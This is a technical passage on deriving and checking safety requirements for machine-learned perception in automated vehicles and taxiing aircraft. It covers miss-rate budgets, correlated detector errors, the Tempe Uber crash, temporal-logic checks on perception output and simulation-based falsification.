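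If the detector misses the stopped car for long enough, the planner stops braking and may accelerate. The worst point for this to happen is 19.65 metres from the stopped car, where the approaching car would be travelling at 7.9 m/s under normal braking. If it accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left. Emergency braking at 2.86 m/s² then takes 15.4 metres, so accelerating for any longer would cause a collision.

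At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds is 5 frames. The tracker drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses, so the detector must miss the stopped car at least $9 + 5 = 14$ times before a crash is possible. The hazardous set contains every sequence with 14 or more misses, consecutive or not. If misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of such a sequence in the longest approach is

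$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l} p^l (1-p)^{55-l}.$$

The team measured $p$ on frames from KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany. It used one special condition, "crowded", meaning more than 10 objects within 40 metres. It added a 99 per cent confidence margin, $2.58\sqrt{m(1-m)/N}$, to each measured rate $m$ to allow for sampling error.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
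| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on frequency of the condition | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach to a stopped car. For the exposure, the team assumes a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames end such an approach. With the crash factor set to 1, the bound is

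$$1 \times 9.98 \times 10^{-5} \times 2.2 \times 10^{-3} = 2.20 \times 10^{-7}$$

per frame.

### The same figure per hour

At 36,000 frames an hour, a probability of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame gives a bound of about 8 × 10⁻³ crashes an hour, or one crash every 125 hours. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 5,000 kilometres.

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites targets of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on US accident rates, and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, based on accidents on German highways. The ISCaP bound is about 12,000 times the US-based target and covers only one scenario. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in 10⁹ hours.

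The comparison is harsh because the bound rests on several pessimistic assumptions. Few intersections have a stopped car waiting at each approach, and the approaching car does not always arrive at the speed limit. The bound also counts even the lightest contact as a crash. Most importantly, it treats any 14 misses as hazardous, although the tracker loses the stopped car only if the detector misses it nine times in a row. If misses were independent, this would happen in about 5 in a billion approaches, even with the table's upper bounds on the miss rates. At 80 approaches an hour, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, below the US target.

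Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a follow-up to ISCaP, tested how pessimistic such a threshold is. In a detailed simulator, they removed detections from a complete driving system as the car approached a stopped vehicle. They did 100 runs for each number of missed frames. Their model predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. The simulated car had no collisions at 23, collided in 17 per cent of runs at 24, and collided in every run at 27. The results differ mainly because the model assumes maximum acceleration during the interruption, while the simulated car accelerated more gently.

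They also show how to divide the budget by severity. In another example, a car approaches at 15 m/s and its planner updates ten times a second. Losing the brakes for fewer than 19 time steps cannot cause a collision, and losing them for fewer than 36 cannot cause one in the most severe injury class. An engineer can therefore permit shorter losses more often than longer ones.

### The effect of 67 test frames

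The crowded condition supplies about 89 per cent of the stopped-car bound, although the detector missed the car ahead slightly less often in crowded scenes. It missed about 3 cars in 67 frames, and the team's confidence margin more than doubled this rate because the sample was small. The sum over 55 frames then magnified the difference between conditions, so a miss-rate bound 1.6 times as high gave a probability 180 times as high.

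Suppose the team had tested 670 crowded frames and found the same miss rate of 0.045. The upper bound would fall from 0.110 to 0.066, and the total from 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, even though the detector had not changed. A developer who relied on the published breakdown might spend months improving the network on crowded scenes, when the easiest way to lower the total would be to label another 600 frames.

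The margin is also too small here because Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation. They consider it adequate for more than 30 frames, but it is poor when only three of the frames contain a miss. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper limit of about 0.154 instead of 0.110. This would raise the total to about 1.6 × 10⁻³ per approach, 16 times the published bound.

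Adding more perception-only conditions makes this problem worse, because each needs its own test frames. Dividing 1,546 frames among 20 conditions leaves about 77 for each. Finer conditions can reveal where a detector is weak, but the budget will look worse until the test set grows with them.

### Cars that the detector never sees

Like the lane-keeping calculation, the sum over 55 frames assumes independent misses. Suppose instead that for one stopped car in a thousand, the detector misses the car in all 55 frames, perhaps because it has an unusual shape or a very dark surface. The hazardous sequence then occurs in at least 1 approach in 1,000, about ten times the computed bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. With 80 approaches an hour, the car would crash about once every 12 hours.

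Such cars, which the detector never sees, would barely change the frame-level metric. They raise the miss rate from 0.052 to about 0.053, an increase much smaller than the confidence margin of 0.015. A better tracker would not help much either, because a tracker can only bridge gaps in a track it has already started. For these cars, a threshold of 24 misses instead of 14 would make no difference.

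Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, and propose separate formulas for the two groups. The dependence is probably substantial. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car in the KITTI data that a lidar detector followed for some time, lost for three frames and then found again. They suspect that the car's distance and black surface caused the misses. A tracker that assumes independent misses with a probability of 5 per cent would calculate, after the third miss, an 11 per cent chance that the car was still there. Motro and Ghosh added a hidden state to the tracker that records whether an object is currently detectable and tends to persist from one frame to the next. With one plausible setting, the calculated chance would be 87.5 per cent. Modelling persistent errors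 improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

The length of a detection gap also affects the risk of a crash more than the number of missed frames does. In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75 per cent, but higher rates made no further difference. The longest period without a detection had a much stronger effect on collisions.

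To rule out persistent misses, a team has to test the detector on many different cars. More frames of the same cars do not help. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detector persistently misses fewer than one car in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cars with no persistent misses. Showing that it meets the US target in the stopped-car scenario would take about 350 million. A second sensor, such as radar, would reduce this number, provided it did not miss the same cars. Engineers can also set requirements for whole sequences of frames, such as a minimum number of detections in each group, but they still have to measure how errors cluster.

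### A budget for missed objects, false objects and wrong positions

The stopped-car example deals only with missed cars, but perception can also report objects that don't exist or put real ones in the wrong place. Yu and colleagues try to cover all of these errors by building on an annex to ISO 21448. The annex multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities of a dangerous scenario, of nobody being able to control it, and of serious injury. Yu and colleagues calculate the same kind of product for each performance limitation and add up the results.

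They assume that the planner and the actuators contribute almost nothing to the risk, because developers can verify them thoroughly in simulation, so they allocate the whole budget to perception. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a probabilistic model of a car at intersections. Perception rarely fails in that model, so most of the risk comes from the driving policy mishandling hazards that perception has detected correctly. A budget that reserves nothing for the planner therefore permits too many crashes from perception errors.

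**Missed and false objects.** Yu and colleagues calculate this part as a weighted sum, which they call a Bayesian model. They divide the road ahead into 25-metre bands. For each band, they take pairs of vehicles from recorded highway traffic, hide the front vehicle from a simulated driver for a set time, and record how often a collision follows. The driver follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance. An optimiser then chooses the permitted rate of misses in each band to minimise test mileage while keeping the total within 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour.

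For misses lasting one second, the limits are 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ an hour within 25 metres, 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 metres, and 1.56 × 10⁻³ between 175 and 200 metres. Separate limits are more useful than a single rate for all distances because they permit about 300 times as many misses between 175 and 200 metres as within 25 metres. A team using the formula in the ISO annex would still need about 510,000 hours without a failure to demonstrate the limit for 25 to 50 metres with 95 per cent confidence.

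The model has a term for false objects, but Yu and colleagues leave it out of the calculation because they expect a car that follows RSS to respond to a false object with little risk of collision. Elsewhere they give a counterexample in which heavy rain produces a false object and the car brakes suddenly with another vehicle close behind.

The limits on position and speed errors depend on how severe a collision would be. In the calculation, a car at 130 km/h follows another at 80 km/h, with 109.4 metres between them, the minimum distance RSS allows. The front car brakes hard. If perception has placed it too far away, the rear car has less room than it needs, and the size of the error determines the impact speed. Yu and colleagues accept a speed difference of up to 50 km/h at impact, which gives a maximum position error of 17 metres. A similar calculation limits the speed error to about 10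 km/h.

The car is therefore allowed to make an error that ends in a collision at 50 km/h. By comparison, Gauerhof and colleagues allowed an error of 50 centimetres for pedestrians at a crossing. Yu and colleagues also leave position and speed errors out of the hourly budget as long as perception stays within the limits, so collisions caused by permitted errors do not count against it. Each limit takes up the whole margin by itself, so a car that places the vehicle ahead 17 metres too far away and also overestimates that vehicle's speed by 10 km/h would hit it harder than the method allows.

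**Dividing the limit between sensors.** A tracker usually combines detections from several sensors, so its limit has to be divided into limits for each detector. Yu and colleagues do this with *Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average improvement in the result when that player joins a group, over all possible groups. The six players here are the accuracy, miss rate and false-alarm rate of a camera detector and of a lidar detector.

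The team gradually replaced real detections with ground truth, ran the EagerMOT tracker on the results, and fitted a linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The lidar miss rate affected the tracker's misses almost eight times as strongly as the camera miss rate did. An optimiser then set the maximum miss rates at 3.49 per cent for the lidar detector and 9.67 per cent for the camera detector, which would supposedly keep the tracker within its limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶.

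Shapley values are a reasonable guide to which detector to improve, but they cannot justify a limit this small. The tracker's starting miss rate was 0.048, and rounding it to three decimals introduces an error of up to 85 times the limit. The values also describe average effects, while the tracker is most likely to lose a car when both detectors miss it at once, as they might in fog. Yu and colleagues leave such joint failures to future research.

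Their final check compares a per-frame rate with a per-hour limit. They report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame and conclude that it meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which they derived for misses lasting a full second. Even ignoring the units, the measured number is 23 times the limit. At 10 frames a second, it corresponds to about five missed frames an hour. Whether that is safe depends on whether those misses occur together, which the test does not measure.

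### When the component changes the exposure

A risk budget treats exposure as a property of the roads. Salay and colleagues write that changing the detector should not affect exposure in practice. They count this as an advantage of ISCaP because, after retraining the network, a team only has to remeasure the frame-level error rates and recompute the bounds. They allow one exception, where the car's driving policy accounts for the detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads.

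That exception is likely to be common. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise the ISO annex for taking exposure from field data as if exposure were independent of the system. In their example, ice falls from a truck onto an automated car. How often the car is behind a truck depends on its route planning, such as whether it prefers highways. Similarly, when Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways, their exposure to freeway construction zones fell to zero without any change in how well they detect cones.

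The probability of a hazardous error sequence also depends on how the car drives. Suppose the planner in the stopped-car example slows the car to 30 km/h because its detector is unreliable. Comfortable braking then takes 41 frames instead of 55. Even if 14 misses are still enough to cause a crash, their probability in uncrowded scenes falls from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, so the same detector looks 50 times better. If the engineers raise the speed again because they trust a later version of the detector, most of this improvement disappears.

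The calculation is therefore circular. To set the permitted error rate, engineers need to know how often the car will be in each scenario, and at what speed and distance. These depend on the planner, which responds to the detector's output, including its errors. If the detector recognises stopped cars late, the car will be closer to them and moving faster, with fewer frames left to correct the mistake. Frequent false alarms make the car brake more often in front of other drivers, so it is more often at risk of being hit from behind.

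The test frames have the same problem. ISCaP defines its metrics on frames that occur while the car drives with this particular detector, but a human was driving when KITTI was recorded. The dataset will therefore contain few frames from a car that has just accelerated towards a stopped vehicle, and engineers need those frames to test whether the detector recovers in time. They can start with exposure figures from human driving, build the system, and then measure exposure and error rates again with the complete car. If the new figures exceed the budget, the engineers have to change the detector or the planner, which can alter the exposure again.

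## Requirements over sequences of frames

The calculations for the lane-keeping car and the stopped car both led to error rates for single frames, but a single wrong frame rarely hurts anyone. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car moves 1.4 metres between frames. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next, the planner loses at most a tenth of a second, and usually nothing, because the tracker fills in the missed detection. The danger comes from a run of misses long enough for the tracker to drop the pedestrian, as in the stopped-car example. The requirement therefore has to limit how misses accumulate during one encounter.

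### One image at a time

Network verifiers mostly work on single inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in the field's annual contest as one network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit. Its example is a handwritten-digit classifier with one image and a limit on how far the pixels may change. Any statement about successive frames requires several applications of the same network, which the contest's old specification format could not describe. A new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, was released in 2026 to remove this and other restrictions, and every benchmark in the contest's regular track has a version in the new format.

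In principle, an engineer can now ask a verifier to prove that a network finds a sign in at least 6 of 12 successive images. A counterexample would be a sequence with seven misses, and there are 792 ways to choose which seven. The verifier would have to analyse 12 copies of an image network together. The engineer would also have to define which sequences of 12 images a camera could record. That is harder than defining which single images it could record, because all 12 must show the same scene from a moving vehicle.

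Some verifiers can already handle video. The tool in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole clip as one block of numbers. It computes a set that contains every output a video classifier could give if each pixel in each frame changed by up to a fixed amount. If every output in the set leads to the same label, the classifier provably gives every such clip that label. The proof covers many frames at once, but it establishes only local robustness. It also applies to a network that reads a whole clip and returns one label, not to a single-frame detector followed by a tracker. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) makes a similar point about the contest's methods in general, noting that they analyse a network's inputs and outputs in isolation.

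For now, engineers who need a requirement on a sequence of frames usually calculate one. They choose a rule for combining the frames, then work out how often the network may fail on each frame.

### Six detections in twelve images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), from NASA's Ames Research Center, does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the sign. A simple rule, called *K-out-of-N confirmation*, then confirms the sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of 12 images, in any order.

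A missing alert counts as a failure with minor consequences because the pilots are also looking out for signs. Aviation rules allow such a failure about once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier case study of the same system used this figure to allocate 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network fails to detect, then halved it because an average flight passes two signs. Pai adopts the resulting limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

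The number of images depends on the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 m/s². Stopping therefore takes about 66 metres. The system looks for signs from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. That is enough time for twelve images at about ten a second.

The rule fails to confirm a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If each miss has probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

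$$P(\text{not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

At a miss rate of 0.1 this gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The result reaches that limit at a miss rate of about 0.124, so Pai's requirement of at most 0.1 leaves a margin.

The highest permissible miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule. It would fall to about 0.083 if the rule required seven detections and rise to about 0.172 if the rule required five. A lower threshold also makes false detections more likely to add up to a false alert. Pai leaves false alerts to later work and concedes that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic. The earlier case study used a formula based on the Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 when five detections were required. Under the binomial formula, that miss rate gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the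 target.

Pai also derives how many test samples a team needs to measure the miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data:

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the number of independent samples, $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error and $\delta$ the probability of a larger error. Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta$ to 10⁻³. These values give 26,393 samples.

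### Signs that the network misses every time

Pai's formula has the same weakness as the stopped-car calculation. Suppose the network misses 1 per cent of signs in all of their images and misses the other signs in 9 per cent of theirs. The average miss rate is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.09 = 0.0991$, so the network meets the requirement of 0.1. But the system fails to confirm at least 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

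Much weaker dependence also raises the failure probability. Suppose each sign has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1. If the results for any two images of the same sign have a correlation of only 0.01, the failure probability rises from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, just below the target. With a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 8.1 × 10⁻³, about 40 times the target. A correlation above 0.1 would not be surprising for images taken a tenth of a second apart.

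The derived test size does not guard against this. If a team fills its test set with complete approaches of 12 images each, 26,393 images cover only about 2,200 approaches. About 22 of them would end without a confirmation, but the team would not notice if it computed only the average miss rate. The images would also not be independent samples. To get independent samples, the team would have to take one image from each of 26,393 approaches, and that test set would contain no sequences.

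### Independence as a design assumption

Pai acknowledges that successive images of a runway are correlated, so the network's results violate the assumptions behind the binomial formula, but assumes independence only to set the requirements. A team that verifies them must use dependent data and may not reuse the formula. Pai argues that the requirements meet the target by construction, and that they describe the tolerable worst case because random misses lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong.

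The point about verification is sound. The first of Pai's ten requirements is the target itself, a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign during a taxi operation. A team can test it by running the network and the confirmation rule on recorded approaches and counting the signs the system fails to confirm. The test works however the misses are distributed within an approach. The network that always misses 1 per cent of signs would fail about 264 times in 26,393 approaches, when the target permits about five. If the approaches are independent and at most one fails, the team can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the target. Recording that many approaches is expensive, but the team would need the same number anyway to get 26,393 independent images.

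The claim that the requirements meet the target by construction is wrong for any network whose misses cluster. The network in the example satisfies the limit on single images, but its failure probability is 50 times the permitted value, so independent misses are not the worst case.

The per-image limit isn't necessary either. Suppose a network misses each sign in the first six images, when it is still small, and detects it in the last six. The network's miss rate is 0.5, five times the limit, but the system confirms every sign. A detector that improves as the aircraft gets closer is more realistic than one with a constant miss rate, and a team using the limit could reject such a detector.

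Another of the ten requirements has a similar problem. Pai limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which permits at most two misses. A network with independent misses and a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed this limit in about 11 per cent of approaches, although the confirmation rule tolerates six misses.

Evidence that the system is safe has to come from the sequences, but the per-image rate is still useful during development because engineers can measure it with little effort after each training run.

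### The Tempe crash

Counting hits and misses relies on later components being able to connect detections of the same object. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined a fatal crash in which those components could not do this. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when a woman walked a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was about 107 metres away. The system reported no sensor faults and kept tracking her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

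| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
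| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions changed. The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the system assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's previous positions, so it treated the woman as a new object with each new class, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

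The car still had time to stop when the system settled on "bicycle". It was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact and needed about 42 metres to stop, given that its software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the deceleration by up to 5 m/s² each second. The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for a second and relied on the human operator, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. She had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB also faulted Uber's safety culture, so the classifications were only one of several causes.

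Frame-by-frame metrics would have been little help in finding this problem. A metric that counts any detection as a success, whatever its class, would rate the system highly on this approach. A metric that requires the class "pedestrian" would count every frame as a failure, and would give the same score to a detector that classified her as a bicycle in every frame. Neither metric measures how often the class changed, and those changes made the system discard her previous positions.

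A stable class alone would not have been enough. Each time the class stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because that was the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle. The network had to classify her consistently and correctly, or the path prediction had to rely less on class.

Uber took the second route and changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes. This weakens the requirement on the network, since a change of class does less harm. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and told the NTSB that the new software would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. The new version contained other changes too, so the result does not show how much the retained positions contributed.

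### A logic for objects that come and go

Engineers can write requirements like "the class must not keep changing" in a temporal logic. For runs of a whole vehicle, they usually use signal temporal logic, which describes quantities such as speed and distance over time. *PerceMon* (2021) points out that this logic needs a fixed number of signals, but the number of objects in a camera image changes constantly.

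*Timed Quality Temporal Logic* (TQTL) can express requirements over sequences of frames. It describes the output of perception as a series of frames, each containing a set of objects, and gives every object an identity number, a class and a confidence score. Formulas can refer to all objects in a frame or to at least one of them, and can use operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". They can also store the current frame under a name, so that a later part of the formula can refer to the number of frames or seconds that have passed since then.

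*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends TQTL to *Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (STPL), which adds operations on image regions, such as the overlap of two bounding boxes or the area of one. An engineer can then require an object's box to overlap its earlier position, which rules out sudden jumps.

Parts of their example requirements combine into a formula that would have applied in Tempe:

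$$\Box\, \forall id_1@x.\ \Big( P(id_1) > 0.8 \Rightarrow \Box \big( \mathcal{F} - x \le k \Rightarrow \exists id_2.\ ( id_2 = id_1 \wedge C(id_2) = C(id_1) ) \big) \Big)$$

The box symbol means "always", $P$ is the confidence score, $C$ is the class, and $\mathcal{F} - x$ is the number of frames since frame $x$. The formula means that whenever the detector's confidence in an object in frame $x$ is above 0.8, every frame up to $k$ frames later must contain an object with the same identity and class.

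The logic does not determine the value of $k$ or the threshold of 0.8. Hekmatnejad and colleagues choose such numbers for illustration. To derive $k$ from a safety requirement, an engineer would have to calculate how long the tracker and planner can function without a stable object, as in the stopped-car example.

Taken literally, the formula is also too strict, because cars often leave the edge of the image. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore write a version which says that if an object detected with high confidence disappears and was not near the edge, another object must have been in front of it.

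### Checks on real recordings

Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested their requirements on detections from the SqueezeDet network in six consecutive frames of the KITTI dataset, spanning a fifth of a second. The detections violated a requirement that objects keep their class, because the network classified the same object as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third.

The formula above would have missed this change. The network's confidence in the cyclist never exceeded 0.75, so the condition "above 0.8" excluded the cyclist from the check. Only a car met the condition, and its class never changed. A high threshold prevents many false alarms, but it also excludes the objects that the detector is most likely to confuse.

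The same frames contain an apparent change of class caused by a numbering error. In the fifth frame, object 2 changes from a cyclist to a pedestrian, and its box shrinks from 212 to 107 pixels wide. The new box almost coincides with that of object 3, a pedestrian, in the previous frame. The researchers had assigned the numbers by hand, and the number 2 had moved to a different detection. STPL normally assumes that a tracker identifies every object correctly, so a violation can result from an error in the tracker rather than the detector. As an alternative to a tracker, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching objects whose boxes overlap and whose classes agree. This works for some requirements, but requiring the classes to agree prevents it from revealing a change of class.

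The team also applied the rule about disappearing objects to KITTI's human-made labels. In 17 of 21 sequences, it found that annotators had applied the label "largely occluded" inconsistently. The program found three such labels in a sequence of 390 images in less than two seconds. In another public dataset, nuScenes, a car was missing from the lidar labels in one frame and present in the next. A requirement that an approaching car already exist in the previous frame revealed the missing label.

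Like the other consistency conditions in a partial specification, these checks only compare perception outputs with each other, so they need no ground truth. When ground truth is available, the same logic can also limit how far and how often perception deviates from it.

Without ground truth, these requirements cannot catch an error that stays the same from frame to frame. A detector can satisfy all of them while placing every pedestrian two metres too far away or always classifying a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. If a detector never reports a particular object, there is nothing to compare. A detector that reports no objects at all satisfies every formula that begins "for every object". The checks would therefore not find the signs that Pai's network might miss in all 12 images, and those misses are the most dangerous.

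### From a violation to a response

A car could also run such checks while it drives. STPL's published tool works on recordings, while *PerceMon* checks the output of perception during operation. Checking arbitrary STPL formulas can take impractically long, but a computer can check a restricted class of them efficiently. In Tempe, a check for changes of class could have raised an alarm more than five seconds before the impact, when the classification changed from "vehicle" to "other".

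The engineers would still have to decide how the car should respond. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that it is difficult to turn a safety objective into a requirement for a monitor when perception relies on machine learning. A car that stops for every object its laser senses, for example, would be too cautious to be useful. A car that braked hard at every change of class would have the same problem. Judging by the positions of the boxes, SqueezeDet changed the class of the KITTI cyclist twice and lost the cyclist once, all within a fifth of a second of ordinary traffic. A milder response, such as keeping the old track and slowing down slightly, would make false alarms less disruptive. In Tempe, keeping the old track would also have preserved the positions that the system could have used to predict the woman's path.

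## Finding by simulation which perception errors cause accidents

A requirement on a sequence of frames contains numbers, such as how many frames an object may be missing. Engineers can look for these numbers by simulating the whole car with faulty perception and recording which faults end in a collision. They cannot try every possible fault, so they need a way to focus the search on the dangerous ones.

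### A requirement as a number

Signal temporal logic (STL), the logic for quantities such as speed and distance, makes this possible because each formula has a *robustness* value. The value is positive if a simulated run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin. If a car must always stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, the robustness of a run is

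$$\rho = \min_t \left( d(t) - 2 \right),$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance at time $t$. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two values. If a requirement combines a distance and a speed, "and" compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects which runs look most dangerous.

Falsification is a search for inputs that make the robustness negative. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a robustness of +0.42, while full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail test would not show how close the first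 run came to violating the limit.

Established tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo search with numerical optimisers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs instead, and it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. For six requirements it usually found a violation on the first attempt, which a numerical optimiser can hardly do because it starts without any information. The language model also receives the signal names, and a name like "throttle" strongly suggests which input to change to make a car go too fast.

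For driving, engineers also have to describe the scenes they want to search. Scenic is a programming language for this purpose, in which a few lines can define a badly parked car at a random angle to the kerb. The VerifAI toolkit samples scenes from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator and uses the robustness values to choose the next scenes. It also collects the failures in a table so that engineers can look for common features.

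### The region of uncertainty

A camera makes the search much larger. Even a small colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible versions. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, found a way to postpone dealing with images, by first replacing the image classifier with two extreme versions:

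1. Simulate the car with a perfect classifier, and record the set $U^+$ of starting conditions from which it meets the requirement.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong, which gives the set $U^-$.
3. Compute the *region of uncertainty*, $U^+ \setminus U^-$. From these starting conditions, the car is safe with perfect perception and crashes with perception that is always wrong.
4. Search this region for images that the real classifier gets wrong, and simulate the car again with those errors.

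Outside the region, the classifier supposedly makes no difference, because the car either avoids the collision with both versions or crashes with both.

The team tried this on a simulated emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and AlexNet, an image classifier, to warn it of the vehicle ahead. The team therefore only had to look for classifier errors beyond 30 metres. It generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. The team then simulated the consequences of such misses:

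| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | +7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | +7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | +9.93 | No collision |

Robustness is the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead, in metres. The car that started at 28 mph came no closer than 9.93 metres. The value of −24.60 apparently means that the simulated car drove through the obstacle and ended up 24.6 metres beyond it. In the 27 mph case, the team moved the obstacle sideways so that AlexNet recognised it, and the robustness rose to +9.09.

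A test of AlexNet alone would have counted all six misses equally. But whether a miss causes a collision also depends on the braking controller. At 25 mph, a car can stop within the 30 metres that radar covers by braking at only 2.1 m/s². The simulated controller evidently braked too late or too gently after the radar took over, and a better one could have prevented a collision after the same miss.

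Dreossi and colleagues also tested a second classifier, Inception-v3, which missed a car 4.88 metres away. This error had no effect because the system relied on radar at that distance. The approaching car started so close that it crashed at any speed from 4 mph upwards, and it would have crashed even with a perfect classifier.

### Errors outside the region

A classifier that is sometimes right can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong, which the method assumes is the worst possible classifier. Suppose an obstacle sticks out slightly into the lane, leaving just enough room to pass. With perfect perception, the car slows down early. If the car never detects the obstacle, it drives past it. If the car detects it only at the last moment, it may swerve into the next lane and hit someone. The region of uncertainty would not include this case, because the car is safe both with perfect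 perception and with a classifier that is always wrong.

The search also cannot prove that the car is safe. It ends when it finds a collision or the engineers run out of time. Dreossi and colleagues accept that for systems this complex "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". They suggest that a verifier could one day prove the two extreme versions safe or unsafe and then cover the whole region systematically. This would be the kind of compositional proof that the tool ScenicProver supports.

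Results on real images support the idea that only some errors matter. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran a detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 frames of the nuScenes dataset. The higher resolution changed their measure of braking quality in only 273 frames, or 8 per cent. Across several datasets and planners, 34 to 62 per cent of the changes that mattered made the result worse. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed, but the car wrongly estimated that the bus was in its path, so the controller braked hard for no reason.

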